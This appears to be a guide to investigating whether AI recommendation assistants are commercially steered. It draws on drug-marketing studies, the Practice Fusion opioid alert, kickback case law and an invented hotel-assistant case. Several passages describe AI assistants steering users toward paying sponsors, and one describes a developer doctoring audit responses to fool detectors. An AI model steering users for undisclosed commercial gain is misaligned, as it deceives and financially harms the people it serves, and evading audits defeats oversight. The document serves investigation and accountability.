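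A better comparison may have existed. A Purdue document from October 2016 contains a proposal to compare doctors in the alert's "test group" with a control group. Investigators should ask for the data from any such comparison and find out whether the company chose the control group at random.

### Comparing doctors who accepted meals with those who did not

Researchers without access to a company's experiments have often matched payments to prescriptions. DeJong and colleagues (2016) did this for four brand-name drugs in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals and physician prescribing*. The 279,669 doctors they studied had received 63,524 payments connected with those drugs between August and December 2013, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe*. Almost all the payments were meals, which cost less than $20 on average.

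Doctors who had accepted a single meal were more likely than other doctors to prescribe the promoted drug over its alternatives. The odds ratio was 1.18 for the cholesterol drug Crestor, 1.52 and 1.70 for the blood pressure drugs Benicar and Bystolic, and 2.18 for the antidepressant Pristiq. If other doctors chose the promoted drug for 10% of their prescriptions of that type, an odds ratio of 1.18 would correspond to about 12% among doctors who had accepted a meal, and 2.18 to about 19%.

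DeJong and colleagues described this as an association, not proof of cause and effect. Sales representatives may choose to visit doctors who already like their drug. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* found that doctors who received gifts wrote more prescriptions per patient, but it also acknowledges that companies might target doctors who prescribe expensive drugs.

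*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched 102,590 doctors on their characteristics. Those who had received payments in 2016 had 57.8 more insulin claims in 2017 than those who had not, but the difference in the change from 2016 to 2017 was only 2.4 claims. Most of the gap therefore already existed in 2016. It might reflect the doctors' earlier preferences, but it might also reflect earlier payments, in which case the true effect could be larger than 2.4 claims.

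A match between hotels' commissions and their share of recommendations is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Researchers can better judge whether marketing affects prescribing when something outside the doctor's control changes the marketing. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives. They compared 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the restrictions. The average market share of promoted drugs, initially 19.3%, fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 9%.

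This is better evidence of causation than the meal study. As in a before-and-after comparison of contracts, each doctor's earlier prescribing is the baseline, and the comparison group accounts for changes that affect doctors everywhere. Because the hospital set the policy, the result also does not depend on which doctors chose to accept meals.

The evidence is still weaker than a randomised experiment. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* describes the result as "a direct causal link", but a hospital that restricts sales visits might also start encouraging doctors to prescribe generic drugs, which could also reduce prescriptions of the marketed drugs. A fall in prescriptions also does not prove that patients benefited. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a review of earlier studies, reports that doctors in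 places that restricted marketing were slower to adopt new medicines, some of which may have been better than the old ones.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, applied the same approach to Practice Fusion. They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted its software by 2015 with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows average yearly claims per doctor in the US Medicare programme for long-acting opioids, including extended-release ones.

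| Doctors | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, during the alert | 2019–2021, after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Used other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Opioid prescribing was falling across the country. Between the first two periods, annual claims per doctor fell by 2.5 among Practice Fusion's doctors and by 3.6 among the other doctors, so Practice Fusion's doctors had about 1.1 more claims than expected. Without that comparison, the fall in their claims would have suggested that the alert did no harm. After adjusting for differences between patients and areas, Li and Zhou estimated an increase of 5.9%, or about 0.8 claims per doctor per year.

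Two further results support the conclusion that the alert was responsible. The groups had followed similar trends before 2015, and the alert had no significant effect on short-acting opioids, which Purdue was not trying to promote. However, the estimate is limited because Li and Zhou identified doctors by the software they had adopted, not by whether they saw or followed an alert, and because the main data cover only Medicare patients.

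The effect persisted after Practice Fusion removed the alert. From 2019 to 2021, its doctors had 11.6% more claims for long-acting opioids than expected. Li and Zhou found similar effects among doctors who had moved to new places or employers, which suggests that doctors had formed a habit and were not just renewing prescriptions for the same patients.

An assistant's recommendations may return to normal when a sponsor stops paying, but users may keep buying the brand they have become used to. Investigators who use the end of a contract as a test and look only at sales could therefore wrongly conclude that the payments had no effect. Sales from after the contract are also a poor baseline, because they may still reflect the steering.

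### Proving causation with totals in the Neurontin case

Neurontin is an epilepsy drug that Pfizer also promoted for unapproved uses, such as treating bipolar disorder and migraine. Kaiser, a large American health insurer and hospital operator, sued Pfizer to recover what it had spent on prescriptions for those uses. In 2010 a Boston jury found for Kaiser, and the damages were about $142 million after the tripling that the law requires.

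Pfizer argued on appeal that every doctor prescribes for individual reasons, so statistics about doctors in general could not prove that its marketing had caused Kaiser's losses. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and nearby states, rejected this argument in *Kaiser v. Pfizer* (2013). It accepted a regression by the economist Meredith Rosenthal that measured how prescriptions rose and fell with Pfizer's promotion. A simplified version looks like this:

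prescriptions = a + b × promotion + c × other factors

Suppose the fitted equation predicts 100,000 prescriptions with Pfizer's actual promotion and 40,000 with the unlawful promotion set to zero. The unlawful promotion then caused an estimated 60,000 prescriptions, or 60% of the total. Kaiser did not have to identify those prescriptions or question each doctor.

An investigator of a recommendation model can make the same calculation with better data. Rosenthal had to infer the effect of promotion from changes in promotion over time, but the investigator can replay requests without the commercial input and directly estimate how many recommendations would have changed. The investigator still needs to estimate how many users would have followed the recommendations made without that input.

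Courts do not always accept aggregate evidence of influence. In 2010 the appeals court in New York refused to let insurers sue as a group using general evidence to prove a similar claim about the antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, because doctors could have had many reasons for prescribing it. Investigators should therefore support a statistical estimate with other evidence, such as the deployer's own forecasts or testimony from users.

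### Whether a kickback must have changed the decision

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay someone, or accept payment, for recommending a product that a federal health programme covers. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the payment changed a prescription, so Practice Fusion could have committed the crime even if every doctor had ignored its alert.

Causation matters when the government uses the False Claims Act to recover payments for false bills. Since 2010, the law has treated a bill as false if it includes items "resulting from" a kickback, and appeals courts disagree about what those words require.

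In *Greenfield v. Medco* (2018), a whistleblower accused a pharmacy company of donating to haemophilia charities in return for recommendations. The Third Circuit held that the donations did not have to change any patient's choice of pharmacy. But the whistleblower had to identify at least one bill for a patient who had been exposed to the recommendation, and he lost because he had not.

Other courts require but-for causation, a stricter test under which the purchase must be shown not to have happened without the kickback. The Eighth Circuit adopted it in 2022 and the Sixth Circuit in 2023. The First Circuit followed in February 2025 in *United States v. Regeneron*, a case about donations to a charity that helped patients pay for the company's eye drug. Under that ruling, the government can instead prove that someone falsely certified that a bill complied with the kickback law.

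The civil settlement with Practice Fusion did not resolve this disagreement. The government alleged that kickbacks had "tainted" the prescriptions and so made the bills false, but the company settled, so no court decided whether that taint was enough.

These laws cover only certain kinds of healthcare spending, but the different standards are useful for planning any investigation of a recommendation model.

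| Rule | What an investigator would have to show |
|---|---|
| The crime of taking a kickback | The deployer knowingly accepted payment in return for recommending a product |
| *Greenfield* | At least one user received the paid recommendation and then bought the product |
| *Regeneron* | The purchase would not have happened without the payment |
| *Kaiser v. Pfizer* | The payment caused an estimated share of purchases, with other evidence to support the estimate |

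Suppose logs show that 100,000 people bought a drug after an assistant recommended it. In a replay without the sponsor's payment, the assistant still recommends the drug to 80,000 of them. Under *Greenfield*, the investigator could rely on all 100,000 purchases, because every buyer was exposed to the recommendation. Under the stricter test, the investigator could count only the other 20,000. If 30% of those 20,000 buyers would have bought the drug anyway, the payment caused 14,000 purchases.

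The stricter test is especially hard to meet when steering is widespread but weak. If the payment raises a drug's share of recommendations from 30% to 35%, it caused at most five of every 35 recommendations for that drug, or about 14%. Without further evidence, no particular recommendation is more likely than not to have resulted from the payment. The same problem arises with Practice Fusion, where Li and Zhou's estimate implies that the alert caused about one in 18 long-acting opioid claims while it was active. The total harm can be large even when an investigator cannot identify any patient the alert affected.

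Investigators can sometimes replay a ranking formula to identify the individual recommendations that a payment changed. With a language model, they can usually estimate only how much the payment changed the probability of a recommendation. They may therefore need a court that accepts evidence of the total effect, or a claim, such as deception, that doesn't require proof of individual decisions.

### Medical AI assistants that sell advertising

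OpenEvidence is an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions using medical research. It is free for verified clinicians in the United States and earns money from advertising, including ads from drug companies. The company said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it daily. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that earns much of its revenue from drug companies' marketing, also offers an AI assistant.

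Advertisements can appear beside an assistant's answers without affecting them. A Practice Fusion employee drew a similar distinction in a 2014 email, warning that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions, unlike running a marketing program with a banner, had "legal implications".

The allegations about Practice Fusion's fourteen alerts suggest that investigators should ask whether advertisers have any influence over which guidelines and studies an AI assistant retrieves, for which patients it mentions a drug, or how it words the answer. For paired queries, investigators can write cases in which a guideline clearly recommends a cheap generic drug over an advertised brand.

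Investigators should also demand any reports that measure how an advertising campaign affected prescriptions. Purdue wanted Practice Fusion to report whether the alert changed prescribing, and other advertisers will probably want similar proof that their money was well spent. If the deployer showed a campaign to randomly chosen doctors, comparing their prescriptions with other doctors' would give better evidence of causation than the meal study or the hospital comparison. Investigators would still need to compare the answers the two groups received to find out whether the campaign worked through the advertisements or the assistant's advice.

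## Combining the evidence: one investigation from complaint to finding

The table rates how much each method, if carried out well, can help establish the four propositions: that recommendations shifted, that users were harmed, that the company's design was the cause, and that the company knew or intended this.

| Method | 1. Shift | 2. Harm | 3. Design | 4. Knowledge | Access needed | Cost | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
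|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box auditing | Some | Strong for identical products | None | None | Ordinary accounts | Low | A popular brand that also pays | Steering of users or topics outside the test |
| Counterfactual querying (replay) | Strong | Some | Strong | None | A test environment | Medium | A prompt edit that changes answers for another reason | A preference learned in training |
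| Training-data discovery | Some | None | Some | Some | Examples, ratings and reward code | High | Honest praise of a partner | Steering in the prompt or ranking code |
| Log analysis | Some | Strong | Some | None | Logs with scores, prices and commissions | Medium | Unmeasured quality that goes with commission | Options filtered out before logging |
| Internal documents | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Emails, launch reviews and test results | Medium to high | A proposal that nobody launched | Steering that nobody wrote down |

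Investigators sometimes gain more by negotiating for more queries than for deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits of small classifiers with different amounts of access and data. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which resembles measuring a shift in recommendations. Increasing the queries per estimate from 4 to 100 generally reduced the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by 1 to 3.

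Access mattered much more when the developer cheated by reporting the classifier's answer to a different input. A detector that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance. Investigators who suspect a doctored test environment therefore need other evidence, such as logs and unannounced queries to the live system.

### The order of steps

Investigators should first preserve the evidence that could disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence this way. The full text that reached the model is usually lost after each request unless the company logs it. Document stores that the model searches change over time, while model weights and training data are relatively stable. Investigators can therefore leave the training data until last, provided the company has preserved it.

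A sensible order is:

1. Demand preservation of the system and its records.
2. Audit the live system from outside, before the company knows what the investigators are testing.
3. Get the ranking code, prompts, contracts and logs, and list every commercial input.
4. Replay logged requests without those inputs.
5. Search launch reviews and emails for the settings that made a difference.
6. Search the training data if a preference remains after the replay or a document mentions training.

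Investigators should send the demands for emails and training data at the start, because companies can take months to answer them. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance and interpreting their results together.

Investigators can stop when they have enough evidence for everything their legal claim requires them to prove and have tested the company's best remaining explanation. They also need a rule for clearing the company. For example, they might agree to close the case if a replay without any commercial input rules out a shift of more than two points, and neither the documents nor the training records suggest a learned preference.

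### An invented case about a hotel assistant

The following case is invented. A company runs an assistant that recommends hotels. A ranking formula chooses a top pick for each request, and a language model writes the recommendation. Partner hotels pay commission on bookings, and other hotels pay nothing. The company promises on its website that commission never affects its recommendations. In June, the owner of a hotel that refused to become a partner complains that the hotel's bookings through the assistant collapsed in March.

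In the outside audit, investigators send each of 600 real travellers' requests to the website three times. Partner hotels make up 30% of hotels in the cities tested but receive 46% of the 1,800 top picks. The margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, allowing for the similarity of repeated answers.

The audit gives investigators a reason to continue, but it doesn't establish any of the four propositions. The company can answer that the assistant recommends its partners because they are larger, better known and more likely to have rooms available. Investigators don't yet know how often the assistant would recommend these partners without the commission.

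The ranking code contains a term called "marketplace value", which adds points for commission. Investigators replay a random sample of 5,000 requests, logged between April and September, through a copy of the system. When they change nothing, the copy reproduces 99% of the logged top picks, and partners receive 46% of its top picks. When they set commissions to zero, partners receive 33%.

The commission therefore raises partners' share by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. This shows that the shift is real and that the company's design causes it. The partners' popularity can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both runs. The result also contradicts the company's promise, so investigators pursuing a US deception claim could stop here.

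The company could still argue that hotels paying more commission are better, much as Trivago argued about its bids. It could also say that nobody realised how much the term affected the results. The investigators can't assume that 33% is a neutral baseline, because the formula may have been trained on clicks that partners gained through past promotion.

The company then hands over the launch review, a document from February that proposes a higher weight on commission. It describes an A/B test in which revenue per request rose by 5% and guests' average rating of their stay fell from 4.31 to 4.26. The head of product approved the launch for March.

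The review shows that the head of product knew about both results, though not that anyone wanted to harm travellers. It also strengthens the evidence of harm. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that a rise in bookings can't distinguish steering from better recommendations, since both can increase sales. The lower ratings make better recommendations a less likely explanation for the rise in bookings.

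With 6,000 ratings in each group and a standard deviation of one star, chance would produce a gap of 0.05 stars or more only about 0.6% of the time. The company can still argue that the gap is too small to matter, or that another change in the same test, such as a new page layout, caused it. Investigators should check the test's settings to see whether the groups differed only in the weight given to commission.

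The investigators search the training examples, rater guidelines and reward code for partners' names and read 3,000 random examples, but find nothing suspicious. This doesn't weaken the other findings, because the replay located the steering in the ranking code. The investigators have no basis for claiming that the company trained its model to favour partners, but they can't rule it out, because the search could have missed a small number of planted examples.

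### What the steering cost travellers

The replay also identifies the hotel that each traveller would have seen without the commission. Suppose that travellers book one in ten of the changed picks, and that these bookings cost an average of $9 more than the hotels they replaced. For every million recommendations:

- 13% of 1,000,000 recommendations is 130,000 changed picks.
- One in ten of those picks leads to a booking, which makes 13,000 bookings.
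- At $9 extra per booking, travellers pay $117,000 more.

At 50 million recommendations a year, the extra cost would be $5.85 million.

The $117,000 is the travellers' loss only if the more expensive hotels were no better. *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (Allen, Brain and Lacerda, 2025) describes a case in which buyers of 4G phones sued because there was no 4G service where they lived. They measured their loss as the price difference between 3G and 4G phones. The court refused to let them sue as a group on that basis, because the phones also differed in brand and features.

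The same objection applies to hotels. If the more expensive hotel was worth $3 more to the average traveller, the net loss per booking was $6, not $9.

| Extra value of the more expensive hotel, per booking | Travellers' net loss per million recommendations |
|---|---|
| $0 | $117,000 |
| $3 | $78,000 |
| $6 | $39,000 |
| $9 | $0 |
| $12 | A gain of $39,000 |

This assumption affects the $117,000 estimate far more than the replay's margin of error, which is about $8,000 in either direction. Investigators can estimate the extra value with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between hypothetical hotels that differ in price, location, breakfast and other features. Their choices show roughly how much they would pay for each feature.

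Steering can harm some travellers even when the net loss is zero. Suppose half of the 13,000 bookings were at hotels worth $18 more to the traveller and the other half at hotels worth nothing extra. The average extra value is $9, so the gains and losses cancel out, but 6,500 travellers lost $9 each, or $58,500 in total.

Investigators should also measure the booking rate for the changed picks, because travellers may book those less often than other recommendations. If travellers cancelled a fifth of these bookings and got full refunds, the $117,000 loss would fall to $93,600.

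Allen and colleagues note that damages are sometimes based on the defendant's gain instead. If partners pay $20 per booking, the 13,000 bookings earn the company $260,000. All of that is gain, because the company would have earned nothing from the hotels that the partners replaced, and it is more than twice the travellers' largest estimated loss.

The estimate must also match the conduct that the court finds unlawful. In *Comcast v. Behrend*, the US Supreme Court rejected a damages model that combined four theories of harm because only one of those theories had survived. If the hotel company had also filtered out cheap hotels, investigators should estimate the effects of the filter and the commission term both separately and together. Otherwise, a ruling that the filter was lawful could make their estimate useless.

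### The same case with less evidence

If the company refuses to allow a replay and its logs contain the top picks but not the scores behind them, the best substitute is the company's own A/B test. Investigators can compare partners' share of top picks in the two groups if the logs record each user's test group. Because the company assigned users at random, this comparison would be nearly as good as a replay.

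If the company has deleted the group labels, investigators can only compare periods. Suppose partners' share was 35% in February and 46% in April. The strongest finding would then be:

> Partner hotels' share of top picks rose from 35% to 46% after the company increased the weight on commission. The company approved the change after a test in which revenue rose and guests' ratings fell.

The timing and the launch review together make it more likely than not that the formula change caused at least part of the rise. But the company can attribute some of the 11 points to the season or new partners. Investigators also can't calculate what travellers lost, because they don't know which hotels the assistant would otherwise have recommended.

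Now suppose the replay goes ahead but the launch review doesn't exist. The strongest finding is:

The commission term raised partner hotels' share of top picks from 33% to 46%. When it changed the top pick and travellers booked the new hotel, they paid an average of $9 more than the original pick would have cost.

The shift and its cause are still well supported. The evidence of harm is weaker without the fall in ratings and depends mainly on how the hotels compare in quality. Someone wrote the commission term, so the company presumably knew it existed, but investigators can't show that anyone knew how it affected travellers.

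Losing the replay would weaken a deception claim based on the company's promise more than losing the launch review would. Losing the review could be worse for a fraud claim, because fraud generally requires proof of knowledge or intent. The Practice Fusion case also relied heavily on documents, since its menu of treatments looked neutral.

### Why results from the same logs are not independent

Suppose investigators find that partners receive 46% of logged top picks, that hotels paying higher commissions tend to rank higher in the logs, and that partners' share falls when logged requests are replayed. All three results rely on the company's commission records, so they don't independently confirm steering. If those records list the wrong hotels as partners, all three results could be wrong.

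In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one positive result raised the chance of steering from 10% to 64%. Suppose a second, independent test has the same 80% detection rate and 5% false positive rate. If it is also positive, it multiplies the odds of steering by 80/5, or 16, and raises the chance to about 97%.

Now suppose the second test uses the same logs as the first. After a positive first result, the second test is also positive 95% of the time if the system steers and 90% of the time if it doesn't, because the same database error affects both tests. A second positive result therefore multiplies the odds by only 95/90, raising the chance of steering from 64% to 65%. Treating the tests as independent would make a moderately strong case look overwhelming.

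*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, an article about combining studies of the causes of disease, recommends comparing results from methods whose main sources of bias are unrelated. The methods must address the same causal question, and researchers should state the likely direction of each bias.

In the hotel case, the outside audit uses pages the investigators saved themselves, which an error in the logs can't affect. But it measures partners' share of recommendations, not the effect of commission, so it can't independently confirm the 13-point shift. Comparing hotels that became partners with similar hotels that didn't would address the same question as the replay. Investigators could do this using saved pages and contract dates from the hotels' own records.

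The launch review's revenue and rating figures probably came from the company's logging system, so the review is not fully independent of the logs. Several emails that repeat those figures help establish who knew them, but don't add evidence that they are correct. Investigators can check the logs by looking up the answers they saved during the audit and by comparing the commission column with partners' invoices. If both match, an error shared by the logs and the review is much less likely.

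### How to word the findings

A finding should state which system and period the investigators tested, what they changed, what they compared it with, and how large the difference was. The sentence suggested for a compliance report in Liu's study claims too much: "at this deployment, 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions."

Liu used one language model as a travel agent and others as simulated travellers. The travellers evaluated the same holiday packages twice, once with a sales message from an agent told to maximise commission and once with a plain factual message. Liu then applied a fixed formula to each traveller's impressions to determine whether they accepted the package. In 143 borderline cases, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points (p = 0.003).

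The recommended package was the same both times, so the experiment measured extra acceptances, not extra recommendations. The plain and sales messages also weren't matched in length or style, so some of the effect could come from sales language in general. Liu acknowledges that the result isn't direct evidence about real customers. A more accurate sentence would be: "In 143 borderline cases with simulated travellers, messages written to maximise commission raised acceptance by 7.7 points compared with plain factual messages."

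The same care applies to the invented hotel case:

| Claim that goes too far | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The assistant puts profit before travellers | In a random sample of 5,000 requests from April to September, the commission term raised partners' share of top picks from 33% to 46% |
| The company set out to harm travellers | The head of product approved the change after a test in which revenue rose and guests' ratings fell |
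| Travellers lost $117,000 | Travellers paid an estimated $117,000 more per million recommendations, before allowing for cancellations or differences in quality |
| The company did not train its model to favour partners | The investigators found no training material that favoured partners, but could have missed a small number of examples |

Leaving out an adjustment can change a figure considerably. In *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, the ACCC reports that travellers overpaid by about A$38 million. That figure doesn't account for refunds, while the Federal Court of Australia's lower estimate does.

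Investigators should state their confidence in each claim separately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun do this in an invented case about a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They assign high confidence to a cause found in the training data, medium confidence to the reconstruction from logs, and low confidence to behaviour seen only from outside. But access alone is a poor guide to confidence. Saved pages that offer the same room at two prices can be excellent evidence of harm, while tracing an answer to particular training examples remains unreliable even with full access.

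The report should also include analyses that gave different results. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, Kaye and Stern (2025) suggest asking expert witnesses which other approaches they considered and what those approaches showed. If the 13-point shift falls to 9 points when investigators exclude hotels that became partners during the test period, they should report both figures and explain which one they prefer.
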